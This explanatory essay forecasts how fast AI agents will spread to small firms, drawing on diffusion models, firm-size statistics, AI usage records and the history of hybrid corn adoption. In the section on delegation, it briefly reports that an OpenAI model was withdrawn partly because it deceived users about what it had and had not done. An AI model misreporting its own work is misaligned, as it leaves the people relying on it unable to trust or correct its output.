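# How fast autonomous AI agents will spread through the economy, and when they will reach small firms

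## What it means for AI agents to spread

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal set by a person, taking a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. Agents can already work through long tasks on their own, but most firms, especially small ones, do not yet use them for much. Economists call the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest diffusion, and the share of adopters often follows an S-shaped curve over time. Where agents are on that curve depends a good deal on what counts as use. A survey can count as users both a firm whose owner once tried an agent on a hotel booking and a firm whose agent deals with suppliers every Friday.

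### Agents, chatbots and older automation

*ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a classification scheme for agents, defines an agent as software controlled by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The software must keep a record of its state between sessions, make multi-step plans towards a user's goal, use outside tools to carry them out, and be able to act without a person approving each step. By this definition, a chatbot is not an agent because it lacks the tools and the lasting state. Traditional automation has no AI model. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents from traditional automation by their ability to pursue a goal without a script that fixes their behaviour in advance.

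A hypothetical ten-person firm fits kitchens, and some of its customers pay late. With a chatbot, the owner can paste in an overdue invoice and ask for a polite reminder. The chatbot writes a decent paragraph, but she has to copy it into an email, address it and send it, then remember to check a week later whether the customer has paid.

Older automation sends payment reminders by fixed rules. The accounting package mails a standard letter to every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days old. Even the customer who wrote last week that two cabinet doors arrived cracked gets the letter, because nobody wrote a rule for damaged goods.

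An AI agent is given a goal, such as keeping the accounts up to date and getting overdue invoices paid. It reads invoices and emails in whatever layout they arrive, compares the bank statement with the ledger, and writes to late payers. If a late payer has complained about cracked doors, the agent holds back the payment reminder and passes the complaint to the owner. It matches each incoming payment to the right invoice, even if the customer left out the reference number, and records it. The next morning, it continues from where it stopped.

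Real products do not divide neatly into chatbots and agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used records from OpenAI to compare ChatGPT, which it treated as a chatbot, with Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other office work, which it treated as an agent. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns called on an outside tool. Tool use is a rough proxy, as the paper acknowledges, but the overlap makes it hard for a shopkeeper to answer a survey that asks whether the firm uses "agents".

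A list of an agent's tools also does not show how independent the agent is. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, separates an agent's action space, the set of things it can do in the world, from its autonomy, which depends on how someone has configured the system. The kitchen firm's agent may have full access to the ledger and still have to ask before every entry, though changing one setting would remove that requirement.

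### What agents can do and cost in late 2026

OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI introduced a $500 monthly plan at the same event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Dots at first required a $100-a-month subscription. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI also extended them to both of its business plans. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced this change and describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities".

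*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free and that Meta plans to make money by taking a cut of transactions. It also describes the technology journalist Casey Newton's trial of a dot. The dot answered a bookkeeper's questions, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy, and helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. This was one person's limited trial, but these are the back-office chores of a small company.

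Agents also come built into software that a firm already has, which spares the owner a separate purchase. Intuit, which says its QuickBooks accounting software has 10 million business customers, advertises a feature that detects a recurring task and offers to take it over: "Say yes once, and it handles it from there." Intuit's example is a report that someone pulls every Monday, which older automation could also handle. Akhtar (2026) cautions in *Overview of Intuit AI in QuickBooks Online 2026* that the AI features vary by subscription, region and stage of rollout.

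For the kitchen firm, one $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, less than a clerk earns in a week. It is unclear whether the price will hold. By OpenAI's own measure, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more demanding everyday tasks, which helps explain how it could offer Dots more cheaply. Forlini also cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and a company in that position may not keep its prices low.

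The subscription is probably the smaller part of an AI agent's cost. Someone also has to connect the bank account, clean up the customer list, decide what the agent may do on its own and check its early work. Economists call this complementary investment, meaning the training, data, software and reorganisation a firm needs before it profits from a new technology.

### Four events between a capable model and a changed firm

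Much confusion about the pace of AI comes from treating four events as one. Capability begins when a model can do a task, and availability begins when a company sells a product that does it. Adoption begins when a firm first puts that product to real use, and delegation begins when the firm hands over the work and stops checking each step.

The kitchen firm might pass through them as follows, with invented dates. In March 2025 a laboratory shows that a model can match payments to invoices. The firm's accounting package gains the feature in autumn 2026. The owner first uses it in spring 2027, and for the rest of that year she approves every reminder and booking before it goes through. Early in 2028, after some weeks with nothing to correct, she switches off the approvals for reminders and for payments under $2,000. Delegation comes nearly three years after capability, and for most of that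 time the technology itself was not holding her back.

Usage records show a gap of this kind between availability and adoption. Johnston and colleagues measured what share of people active on ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days had used Codex. The share was under 1% among people with personal accounts and 17.3% on the accounts of organisations other than OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, almost everyone used it. They argue that if capability alone drove adoption, people with access to the same model would use it at similar rates. They attribute the difference to context, such as access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, staff skills, and whether anyone has a process for reviewing the output.

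The inference is reasonable, though the three groups differ in other ways. OpenAI's staff face no usage limits, and many write software for a living. Organisations that buy accounts for their workers presumably had some use in mind. The figures also count people rather than firms, and a ten-person firm whose owner pays for a personal account would fall in the lowest group.

There is much less evidence on the step from adoption to delegation. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm may use AI tools without delegating economically significant work to them, and that comparable firm-level data on delegated tasks do not yet exist worldwide. Product descriptions reveal little about delegation, since the same agent can be used with or without it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot finds a lower price for a television but starts the refund request only after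 the user approves.

Delegation also comes in degrees. *ASTELD* uses a scale from the think tank Interface that runs from L1, where every action needs an instruction, to L5, where the system operates with no human oversight. When the kitchen firm's owner switches off the approvals, she no longer reviews each ordinary case before the agent acts. She is still far from L5, because she gets the complaints about cracked doors and can open the ledger whenever she likes.

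That check matters for safety because without it the owner depends largely on the agent's own account of its work. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. An owner who approves every booking has a fair chance of catching such a false report, but one who reads a weekly summary may not find out until her accountant tells her months later.

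### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth of use, which economists call the extensive margin, is the share of firms that use a technology at all. Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how much work those firms give it. If the kitchen firm's agent starts by handling late payers and then takes on purchasing, the work rota and the payroll, depth rises several times over while breadth stays the same.

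The share of people who use agents can differ greatly from the share of AI activity that agents account for. Among the personal accounts that Johnston and colleagues studied, a small minority used Codex so heavily that it produced 16.5% of all output tokens, the units in which AI models generate text. For organisational accounts, the share was 63.3%. Counting only users would therefore make agents seem barely important, while counting only tokens might suggest that half of all businesses had adopted them.

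Firms that use AI of any kind also tend to start with only a few business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

The growth in users understates how much the work people give AI agents has changed. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over roughly the same months, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Software estimated those hours, and the agents did not necessarily complete the tasks. Still, the figures suggest that people who adopt agents go on to trust them with larger pieces of work.

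### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose a town has twenty firms. Nineteen have ten workers each, and the twentieth is a factory with 510, so the town has 700 workers. The factory and one of the small firms use agents. The firm-weighted share, which counts every firm once, is two in twenty, or 10%. The employment-weighted share, which counts each firm in proportion to its workers, is 74%, because those two firms employ 520 of the 700 workers.

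If nine more small firms adopt, the firm-weighted share jumps to 55%, while the employment-weighted share rises only slightly, to 87%. More than half the small firms in town have then changed how they work, but the employment-weighted share barely reflects it. That 87% also counts everyone employed at an adopting firm, even though the only people using an agent at the factory may be four people in accounts.

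The US economy has much the same proportions as the town. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites official figures showing that firms with 1 to 49 employees make up 95% of firms and account for 26.6% of jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and account for 56.2% of jobs. The choice of weights therefore changes survey results. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms used AI of any kind around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment.

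Small firms account for a larger share of employment in the European Union than in the United States. Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office, counted 33.1 million enterprises in 2023. Firms with fewer than 50 people made up 99% of them and accounted for 48% of the 162.2 million people employed. The Brussels Times' *Over 33 million companies operate in EU, 99% are small* reports a similar share for 2024, 48.5%, or about 80 million people. Part of the gap with the American 26.6% comes from definitions, since Eurostat includes the self-employed and the American figure covers only firms with at least one employee.

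That boundary leaves out many businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 30.4 million American businesses had no employees in 2023. The bureau's regular survey of business conditions, the main official source on AI use by American firms, covers only employers, so it misses a self-employed electrician who runs the whole office through an agent.

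American agencies also tend to set the upper limit much higher. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the federal agency for small business, defines a small business as an independent business with fewer than 500 employees. By that definition, the United States has 36.2 million small businesses, of which 6.4 million have paid employees, and they account for 45.9% of private-sector jobs. The Census Bureau, using a different data series, counts 5.58 million employers under the same limit, about 800,000 fewer. A company of 400 people has a finance department and probably someone in charge of software. The kitchen firm has neither, and a limit of 50 employees puts the two in separate categories.

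### The question in its exact form

To forecast what share of small firms will delegate recurring work to AI agents, and by when, we have to fix each of these choices. A small firm has fewer than 50 employees, and each firm counts once, whatever its size. Recurring work comes back every week or month, like the kitchen firm's reminders, so a single hotel booking doesn't count. A firm delegates work when it lets the agent complete the ordinary cases without approval at each step, even if a person still handles exceptions and reviews the results. A built-in agent counts as much as one bought separately, provided the firm has delegated work to it.

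## Models of how technologies spread

To forecast when small firms will delegate work to AI agents, we need to explain why a firm that could already use a technology has not adopted it. In epidemic models, the firm has not yet learned enough about the technology from others. In threshold models, it may know enough but have concluded that adopting would be unprofitable. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes the epidemic model as the most common and the threshold model, which it calls the probit model, as the leading alternative. Both produce an S-shaped adoption curve, but they imply different reasons why small firms adopt late and different ways to speed up their adoption.

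### The logistic curve

Suppose that firms meet one another at random, and that a firm adopts a technology only after meeting a user. If S is the share of firms that have adopted, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to S(1 − S). Such meetings are rare at first because there are few users, and rare again at the end because few non-users are left. If only a share K of firms will ever want the technology, adoption grows at the rate

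dS/dt = bS(1 − S/K)

and the solution is the logistic curve

S(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

where K is the ceiling, b is the slope and a depends on how many firms had adopted at the start.

The slope, b, determines how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, the main part of the process. Rearranging the formula gives ln(S/(K − S)) = a + bt. S/(K − S) is 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 at 90%, so bt must grow by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, which takes 4.39/b years. That is 8.8 years with a slope of 0.5 per year and 4.4 years with a slope of 1. The time doesn't depend on the ceiling, so a technology that ends up in 20% of firms can take as long to spread as one that ends up in 90%.

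Zvi Griliches fitted the logistic curve to the spread of hybrid corn in 1957 because it matched the data, according to the economic historian Paul David's *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003). Four years later, Edwin Mansfield explained the curve by firms' contact with existing users. His explanation puts all firms in much the same position, so a small firm adopts late only if it meets fewer users. Demonstrations and trade associations would then be the natural way to speed up adoption by small firms.

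David also points out that if regions start at different dates, the national curve has a lower slope than the regional ones and so understates how fast each region adopts. The same could happen with small firms. Accountants might go from first use to near-saturation in four years, and restaurants might do the same five years later, but a single curve for all small firms would make adoption look slow throughout.

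### Outside influence and imitation

A logistic curve cannot start from zero, since with no users there is nobody to learn from. Frank Bass's 1969 model removes this difficulty by adding an influence from outside the group of users. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. In the form given by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, the model is

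dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

Here p measures adoption that does not depend on other users, for instance in response to advertising, and q measures imitation. If q is larger than p, new adoptions peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch.

An agent built into accounting software probably spreads mostly through p. The owner of the kitchen firm sees an offer on her screen and can accept it without knowing any other users. With invented values of p at 0.02 and q at 0.4 per year, half of the eventual adopters have adopted after 7.4 years. If built-in agents raise p to 0.1 and q stays the same, this takes 3.6 years. These figures measure only the time to first use, and an owner who has accepted the offer may go on approving every entry for a long time.

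*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulated firm that adopts AI when no other firm has. The simulation's designers made the firm heavily reliant on AI and gave it a strong sense of urgency, so the example illustrates Bass's p but doesn't show how many real firms behave that way.

### Thresholds and firm size

David came to doubt the contact model while studying the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more harvest labour on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. Farmers with less land could know all about the machine and still be right not to buy it. Before it made sense for them, reaping by machine had to become cheaper relative to hired labour, and the machine had to improve, as McCormick's did with the design he patented in 1845.

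Suppose a technology pays only for firms of size h or larger, and let G(h) be the share of firms smaller than h. The share of firms that adopt it is then 1 − G(h). If firm sizes stay the same, this share grows only when h falls.

Suppose that an AI agent saves office work worth $500 a year per worker, and that connecting it, cleaning up the data and writing its instructions costs $10,000 in a firm of any size. An owner who wants her money back within a year needs at least 20 workers. Setup costs $2,000 per worker in a firm of five and $20 per worker in a firm of 500.

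Now suppose a software supplier takes over the set-up and charges $20 a month for a subscription that serves five workers. Both firms pay $48 a year per worker, so size no longer affects the cost of set-up and software. Someone still has to check the agent's work, however. Say this takes the owner of the small firm an hour a week, at $40 an hour, while the large firm employs one full-time reviewer at the same rate.

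| Dollars per worker per year | 5 workers | 500 workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of work saved | 500 | 500 |
| Subscription | 48 | 48 |
| Checking | 416 | 166 |
| Net gain | 36 | 286 |

The threshold has fallen from 20 workers to about five. The small firm now gains, but only $180 a year in total, and another six minutes of checking a week would eliminate that gain. If the owner cut her checking to 15 minutes a week, her net gain would rise to $348 per worker. On these assumptions, the smallest firms would gain the most per worker from leaving an agent unsupervised.

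Threshold models can also produce exactly the same curve as models of contact between firms. David shows this with a skewed distribution of firm sizes, the log-logistic, in which the share of firms larger than h is 1/(1 + (h/m)^γ), where m is the median size and γ is higher when firms are more alike in size. If the size threshold for adoption falls at a steady rate λ, adoption follows a logistic curve with slope b = γλ. With γ equal to 1 and a threshold that halves every year, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 6.3 years, even though every firm is fully informed from the start. The slope in this model depends only on how fast the threshold falls and how unequal firms are, whereas Griliches and Mansfield had linked it to the technology's profitability.

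Stokey (2021) likewise argues that early adoption by some users helps a broader set follow, as the technology improves and the cost of adopting it falls. But small firms do not always have to wait for the price to fall. *Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) examined records of early reaper buyers and found surprisingly many small farmers among them. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services had developed, so a farm no longer needed enough land of its own to justify buying a machine. A bookkeeper who sets up one agent and runs it for forty small clients would similarly spread the fixed cost.

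### When it pays to wait

Even a firm that would profit from adopting today may do better by adopting later. In David and Olsen's model, a firm compares what it loses by waiting with what it saves. If B is the yearly gain from using the technology, k the one-off cost of adopting it and r the interest rate, the firm adopts once B exceeds rk plus the amount by which it expects k to fall over the year.

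Suppose the five-worker firm faces the same $10,000 set-up cost but has a more patient owner. The agent would save her $2,500 a year and pay for itself in four years. But if she expects the cost to fall by 40% a year, waiting one year saves her $4,000 plus $500 in interest at 5%. That is more than the $2,500 she gives up by waiting, so she waits. A year later the cost is $6,000 and waiting again would save $2,700, so she waits again. The year after that, the cost is $3,600 and waiting would save only $1,620, so she adopts. A ten-worker firm with the same costs would have adopted at the outset.

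Uncertainty, which the model leaves out, gives a buyer another reason to wait. Until she pays, she can still decide against the agent if it turns out to make expensive mistakes. David also notes that costs fall partly because suppliers learn from experience with the product. If enough buyers wait for a lower price, the price will fall more slowly.

Household solar panels offer some evidence that buyers look ahead. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) tested several models on quarters not used to fit them. A model that assumed short-sighted buyers missed the actual number of adopters by 43% on average. The error fell to 26% in a model that assumed buyers looked partly ahead, and to 16% in the best model, which was fully dynamic.

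A household cannot easily undo a purchase as large as solar panels, but a firm can cancel a $20 agent subscription the next month. What the firm cannot recover is mostly staff time. A cleaned-up customer list will still be useful with next year's agent, but instructions written around one product's quirks may not be. Firms that wait for better agents will therefore probably delay reorganising their work more than they delay a first trial.

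### Telling the explanations apart

An adoption curve alone cannot show whether contact or cost is holding firms back. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, proposes also looking at average use per adopter. If each firm waits until the cost falls below its own threshold, the heaviest users adopt first and the average falls as lighter users join. If firms adopt through chance contact, each new group resembles the last and the average stays level.

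The pattern changes for a technology that becomes more useful as more people adopt it, such as the fax machine. Average use should then rise and later fall in threshold models, but keep rising in contact models. In American data, the number of pages per fax machine rose and then fell, which fits the threshold models. But Cabral concedes that fewer people shared each machine as prices dropped, so use per person may have kept rising. Records of agent use are similarly hard to interpret, because agents keep improving and established users give them more work.

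*Competitive Diffusion* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1993) attributes railroads' slow switch from steam to diesel locomotives to the cost of overcoming barriers to information. The paper points out that railroads kept buying new steam locomotives long after diesels came into use. A railroad that was only waiting for its old engines to wear out would not have bought new steam engines.

The largest test of these ideas on AI suggests that contact between firms and firm size both matter for adoption. In *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024) collected the websites of 1,140,494 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2022 and traced the hyperlinks among 380,805 of them. They used a language model to sort passages about AI into superficial mentions and "deep" knowledge, such as AI in a firm's products, staff or processes.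 They found that 2.2% of firms had either kind of passage and 1.5% had deep knowledge, which the study counts as adoption.

A firm was about 0.19 percentage points more likely to have adopted for each additional percentage point of adopters in its region, and 0.20 points more likely for each additional point in its industry. Firms linked to others with deep knowledge were also more likely to have adopted, especially when the links ran both ways. Two-way links to firms with only superficial knowledge had no significant association with adoption. In most versions of the model, the odds of having adopted were a little over twice as high for a firm with 500 employees as for one with five and the same other measured traits.

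Only 4% of firms had a link to any firm with AI content on its site. Adopters linked heavily to one another and tended to be away from the centre of the wider network. The logistic curve assumes that firms mix at random, which these firms plainly did not. If adoption spreads this way, it can approach saturation within a cluster of software companies and consultants while a kitchen firm still has no contact with any user.

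The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that one firm's adoption caused another's. Neighbouring firms also share workers, customers and universities, which could explain why adoption clusters. Website data omit firms that use AI for tasks such as bookkeeping and have no reason to advertise it, and surveys in several European countries found adoption of around 10%. The data also predate ChatGPT. Dahlke and colleagues suggest that large language models could reduce the expertise a firm needs and so help AI spread beyond these clusters.

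### Spread inside the firm

The models so far cover only a firm's first use of a technology. Mansfield (1963), in *Intrafirm rates of diffusion of an innovation*, studied how use then spreads within the firm, and later researchers cite the paper for the point that this often happens only gradually. Battisti and Stoneman, in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering. They found that even many years after a technology's first use, most firms may have it while only a small part of the industry's output is made with it. Similarly, if 60% of firms use agents and each gives them 20% of its suitable work, agents do 12% of all suitable work.

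Researchers agree less on why the second stage is slow. One explanation is again learning, but within the firm. Stoneman and Battisti (1997), in *Intrafirm Diffusion of New Technologies*, found little support for the field's founding model, and pointed to the time since first adoption, firm size and the other technologies in use. Their later paper, *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies* (2005), explains how much each firm uses a technology by how profitable it is for that firm.

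Much of the growth in business use of AI already comes from existing customers. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that the text generated by ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from firms that had adopted it by June 2025, for which the amount of text generated grew nearly fourfold. Most of this was chatbot use. The American public companies that had adopted were larger than those that had not. A five-person firm has fewer departments to persuade, but it may have nobody whose job is to find more uses for an agent.

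### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a yearly survey finds that 2.0%, 2.9%, 4.2% and 6.0% of small firms delegate work to agents in four successive years. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 30% and a slope of 0.418 matches all four figures, and so does one with a ceiling of 90% and a slope of 0.382.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
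| 2 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 16.5% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 45.7% |
| 15 | 29.2% | 78.7% |

Early on, the term S/K in the growth equation is close to zero under either ceiling, so it has almost no effect on the data. The ceiling becomes apparent when growth slows. The yearly increase peaks a little after year six on the lower curve and near year ten on the higher one. By then, a regulator who had planned for the wrong curve would have lost most of the useful planning time.

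In the solar study, a Bass model fitted to the same early data missed later adoption by 47%, the worst result of any model tested, because the S-shape had not yet appeared. The fitted model put the peak of new adoptions about 24 years after the start. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, gave unbiased estimates from data that ended before the peak. A better search finds the best-fitting curve more reliably, but when two curves agree to within a tenth of a percentage point, ordinary survey error can determine which fits best.

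The ceiling, K, can also change. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models technologies that grow logistically, each with a ceiling that rises as related technologies develop. Better links between banks and accounting packages might raise the ceiling for agents. When the model includes investment, too much of it turns growth into cycles of boom and bust. These effects are theoretical rather than measured, but they are a reason not to treat K as a constant.

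A shift of this kind may already have happened with AI in general. In *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, Garbers and Gregory (2026) found that the share of AI-active firms in their European data rose from 1% in 2016 to 12% in 2024, growing markedly faster after 2022. The acceleration alone is weak evidence of a shift, because every S-curve accelerates in its early years. But it coincided with the arrival of generative AI, so a curve fitted to the years before 2022 would have described the spread of a different product.

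Because some firms stop using a technology, the measured ceiling depends on whether the survey question covers current use or any use to date. If a fraction μ of users stops each year and may later return, current use levels off at K(1 − μ/b). With a ceiling K of 60%, a slope b of 0.5 and one user in ten stopping each year, current use levels off at 48%, while the share of firms that have ever used the technology keeps rising.

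Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than the early data. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) lists the usual ways to forecast before a product is launched: asking managers for their opinions, borrowing figures from similar products, or using Bayesian methods, which start from a stated range of plausible values and revise it as data arrive. For agents in small firms, the most informative comparisons are with older technologies whose adoption curves have leveled off.

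## Adoption records from farming

Farms provide the longest adoption records for very small firms. Most farms are family businesses in which the person who decides whether to buy a new technology also has to make it work. The most studied case is hybrid corn, which reached American farmers in the late 1920s. Until then, growers mostly replanted wind-pollinated seed saved from their own harvest. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yields more. But its offspring lose much of that advantage, so farmers have to buy new seed every year.

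### Hearing of the seed and planting it

In the early 1940s Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, sent his assistant Neal Gross to interview farmers around the Iowa communities of Scranton and Grand Junction. The plan was for 300 interviews, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. In *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities*, Ryan and Gross (1943) based their analysis on 259 farmers, all but two of whom had adopted hybrid seed by 1941. In a later bulletin on the same research, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, they noted that some farmers had used it ten years or more before others.

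Few of the late adopters were late because they had not heard of the seed. Everett Rogers, whose textbook *Diffusion of Innovations* made the study famous, put the average time from first hearing of the seed to adopting it at about nine years. That figure may be too high, because the seed left the experimental stage only in about 1927, which barely allows for a nine-year average, and because the farmers were recalling events from years before. Even if the true average was nearer five years, most of the delay came after farmers knew the seed existed.

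About half the farmers first heard of hybrid corn from a salesman. When Ryan and Gross asked what had most influenced them to plant it, a little under half named neighbours and about a third named salesmen. Salesmen mattered more to early adopters, who had few experienced neighbours to ask. Farmers still get new ideas from each other. In a Purdue University survey, 21.0% ranked other farmers as their top source, compared with 25.6% for farm media and 13.6% for dealers and retailers.

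Farmers could easily test hybrid seed by planting a few acres of it beside their usual corn and comparing the two at harvest. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used Ryan's Iowa data to show that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrid seed the first time. First-time users became bolder only very late in the adoption process.

A small firm can test an AI agent in much the same way. The kitchen firm's owner can give it one supplier's invoices and process the rest herself. She also gets results sooner, since she could compare three month-ends in three months, while three seasons of corn trials took an Iowa farmer three years. Some mistakes will take longer to find, such as a wrongly coded expense that nobody notices until the tax return.

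The kitchen firm owner's neighbours would learn less from her trial of an agent than an Iowa farmer's neighbours learned from a trial of hybrid corn. Anyone driving past the field could see how the corn was standing up to the wind, but passers-by can't see whether the firm's invoices go out on time or how many hours the owner spends correcting them. Accountants and trade associations may have to spread that kind of evidence about agents.

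### A start date, a slope and a ceiling for each state

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some states adopted hybrid seed so much earlier and faster than others. He fitted logistic curves to the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in 31 states and, separately, in 132 smaller districts.

He chose the ceiling by eye, plotting the figures on logistic graph paper and trying different ceilings until the points fell roughly on a straight line. He then estimated the slope by least squares, using only observations between about 5% and 95% of the ceiling. He set the start date as the year the fitted curve passed 10% of the ceiling, as a sign that farmers could by then buy good hybrids in commercial quantities. The last column below is calculated from his slopes.

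| State | Start date | Slope per year | Ceiling, share of corn acreage | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Nebraska | 1939 | 0.62 | 97% | 7.1 |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 53% | 9.8 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Alabama's farmers started adopting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa's and then took twice as long to adopt it. Much of the late start was outside their control, because hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to develop suitable varieties for each locality. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s, so Griliches thought it made no sense to blame them for being slow without allowing for that.

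Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit. Donald Jones had made hybrid seed practical in Connecticut, but the industry grew up in the Midwest's Corn Belt, where farmers planted far more corn. Selling seed also cost less there. Salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed in the Corn Belt. In the South, where corn fields were small and scattered, these visits would have cost too much, so farmers had to go to a store.

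Agents also need local adaptation. A payroll agent has to follow the rules of a particular country, and an agent that orders materials for a kitchen fitter has to work with that trade's catalogues and software. Suppliers will presumably start with the trades and countries that promise the most sales. Firms elsewhere will then look slow to adopt in the statistics, even though nobody has yet offered them a product that works. But a software company can adapt an agent in far less time than the several growing seasons a breeder needed, and it can deliver the agent without visiting the customer.

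The district figures also support David's warning that combining places with different start dates flattens the curve. Missouri's overall slope was 0.57, but eight of its nine districts had steeper slopes, up to 1.19.

All these percentages are shares of acreage rather than of farms, so they depend on both how many farmers planted hybrids and how much of their corn land they used for them. In Iowa, the share of farmers who had tried the seed was higher than the share of acreage planted with it. The closest equivalent for agents would be the share of suitable work that firms give them. The share of firms that have ever tried an agent should rise earlier.

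The data came from postal questionnaires that about 70% of recipients did not return. The government also told its statisticians to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve, which could have produced the S-shape in the data. Griliches read the correspondence and concluded that the figures were based mostly on the questionnaire replies.

Griliches's estimates of the ceilings held up less well than his estimates of the slopes. In 1960 he still expected the South to level off at 70% to 80%, but hybrids reached 96.3% of corn acreage nationally that year. By the time *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) re-estimated the curves with later data, hybrids had spread to nearly all the corn land even in states with low fitted ceilings. Griliches had written that better hybrids or better markets for corn would raise the ceiling, but a forecast based on his figure for Alabama would still have been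 too low by a fifth of the state's corn acreage.

### How much profit explains

Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, by most accounts 15% to 20%. A 15% increase added nine bushels an acre to land that had produced 60, but only three to land that had produced 20. A farm's total gain also depended on its corn acreage. Griliches could account for about two-thirds of the variation in slopes between states using two measures, yield before hybrids and corn acres per farm. Across the smaller districts, the share ranged from 57% to 69%, depending on the form of the equation.

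Rural sociologists objected that this left out the farmer. In their own studies, they attributed early and late adoption to farmers' education, social standing, personality and contact with others. Brandner and Straus (1959) reported in *Congruence Versus Profitability in the Diffusion of Hybrid Sorghum* that Kansas farmers took up hybrid sorghum more readily in areas already familiar with hybrid corn than in areas where sorghum was the more profitable crop.

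Griliches agreed that such traits help predict which individuals will adopt first or last, but he thought they largely cancel out in comparisons between whole states. When he added an index of living standards to his equations, it explained nothing significant. He also noted that "poor people and poor corn are very closely correlated", so the same figures could support either account. The western edge of the Corn Belt helped to separate the two accounts, because adoption was slow there even though farmers were not especially poor, and the land was bad for corn.

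This is a strong argument for starting with what an agent saves when forecasting the overall share of small firms that will use agents, but it is less help in predicting which firms will be first. Part of the reply is hard to test, because Griliches also wrote that with some ingenuity he could redefine 90% of the sociological variables as economic ones. For example, Kansas farmers who knew hybrid corn found hybrid sorghum easier to learn about, which an economist can call a lower cost and a sociologist can call familiarity. A firm that already keeps its accounts online has a similar advantage in learning to use an agent.

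Half a century later, the economic historian Sutch raised a more damaging objection in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), using field trials in which Iowa farmers had grown hybrids and ordinary corn side by side. From 1926 to 1933 the hybrids yielded only about 9% more on average, and 7% more in the district that adopted them first.

Hybrid corn seed cost $6 a bushel during the Depression, and a bushel was enough to plant two acres, so a farmer paid $3 an acre. With corn selling at 32 cents a bushel, he needed more than nine extra bushels an acre to recover that. A typical farmer could expect fewer than four, and a very good one perhaps six. Sutch concludes that the earliest adopters were not responding to a clear profit.

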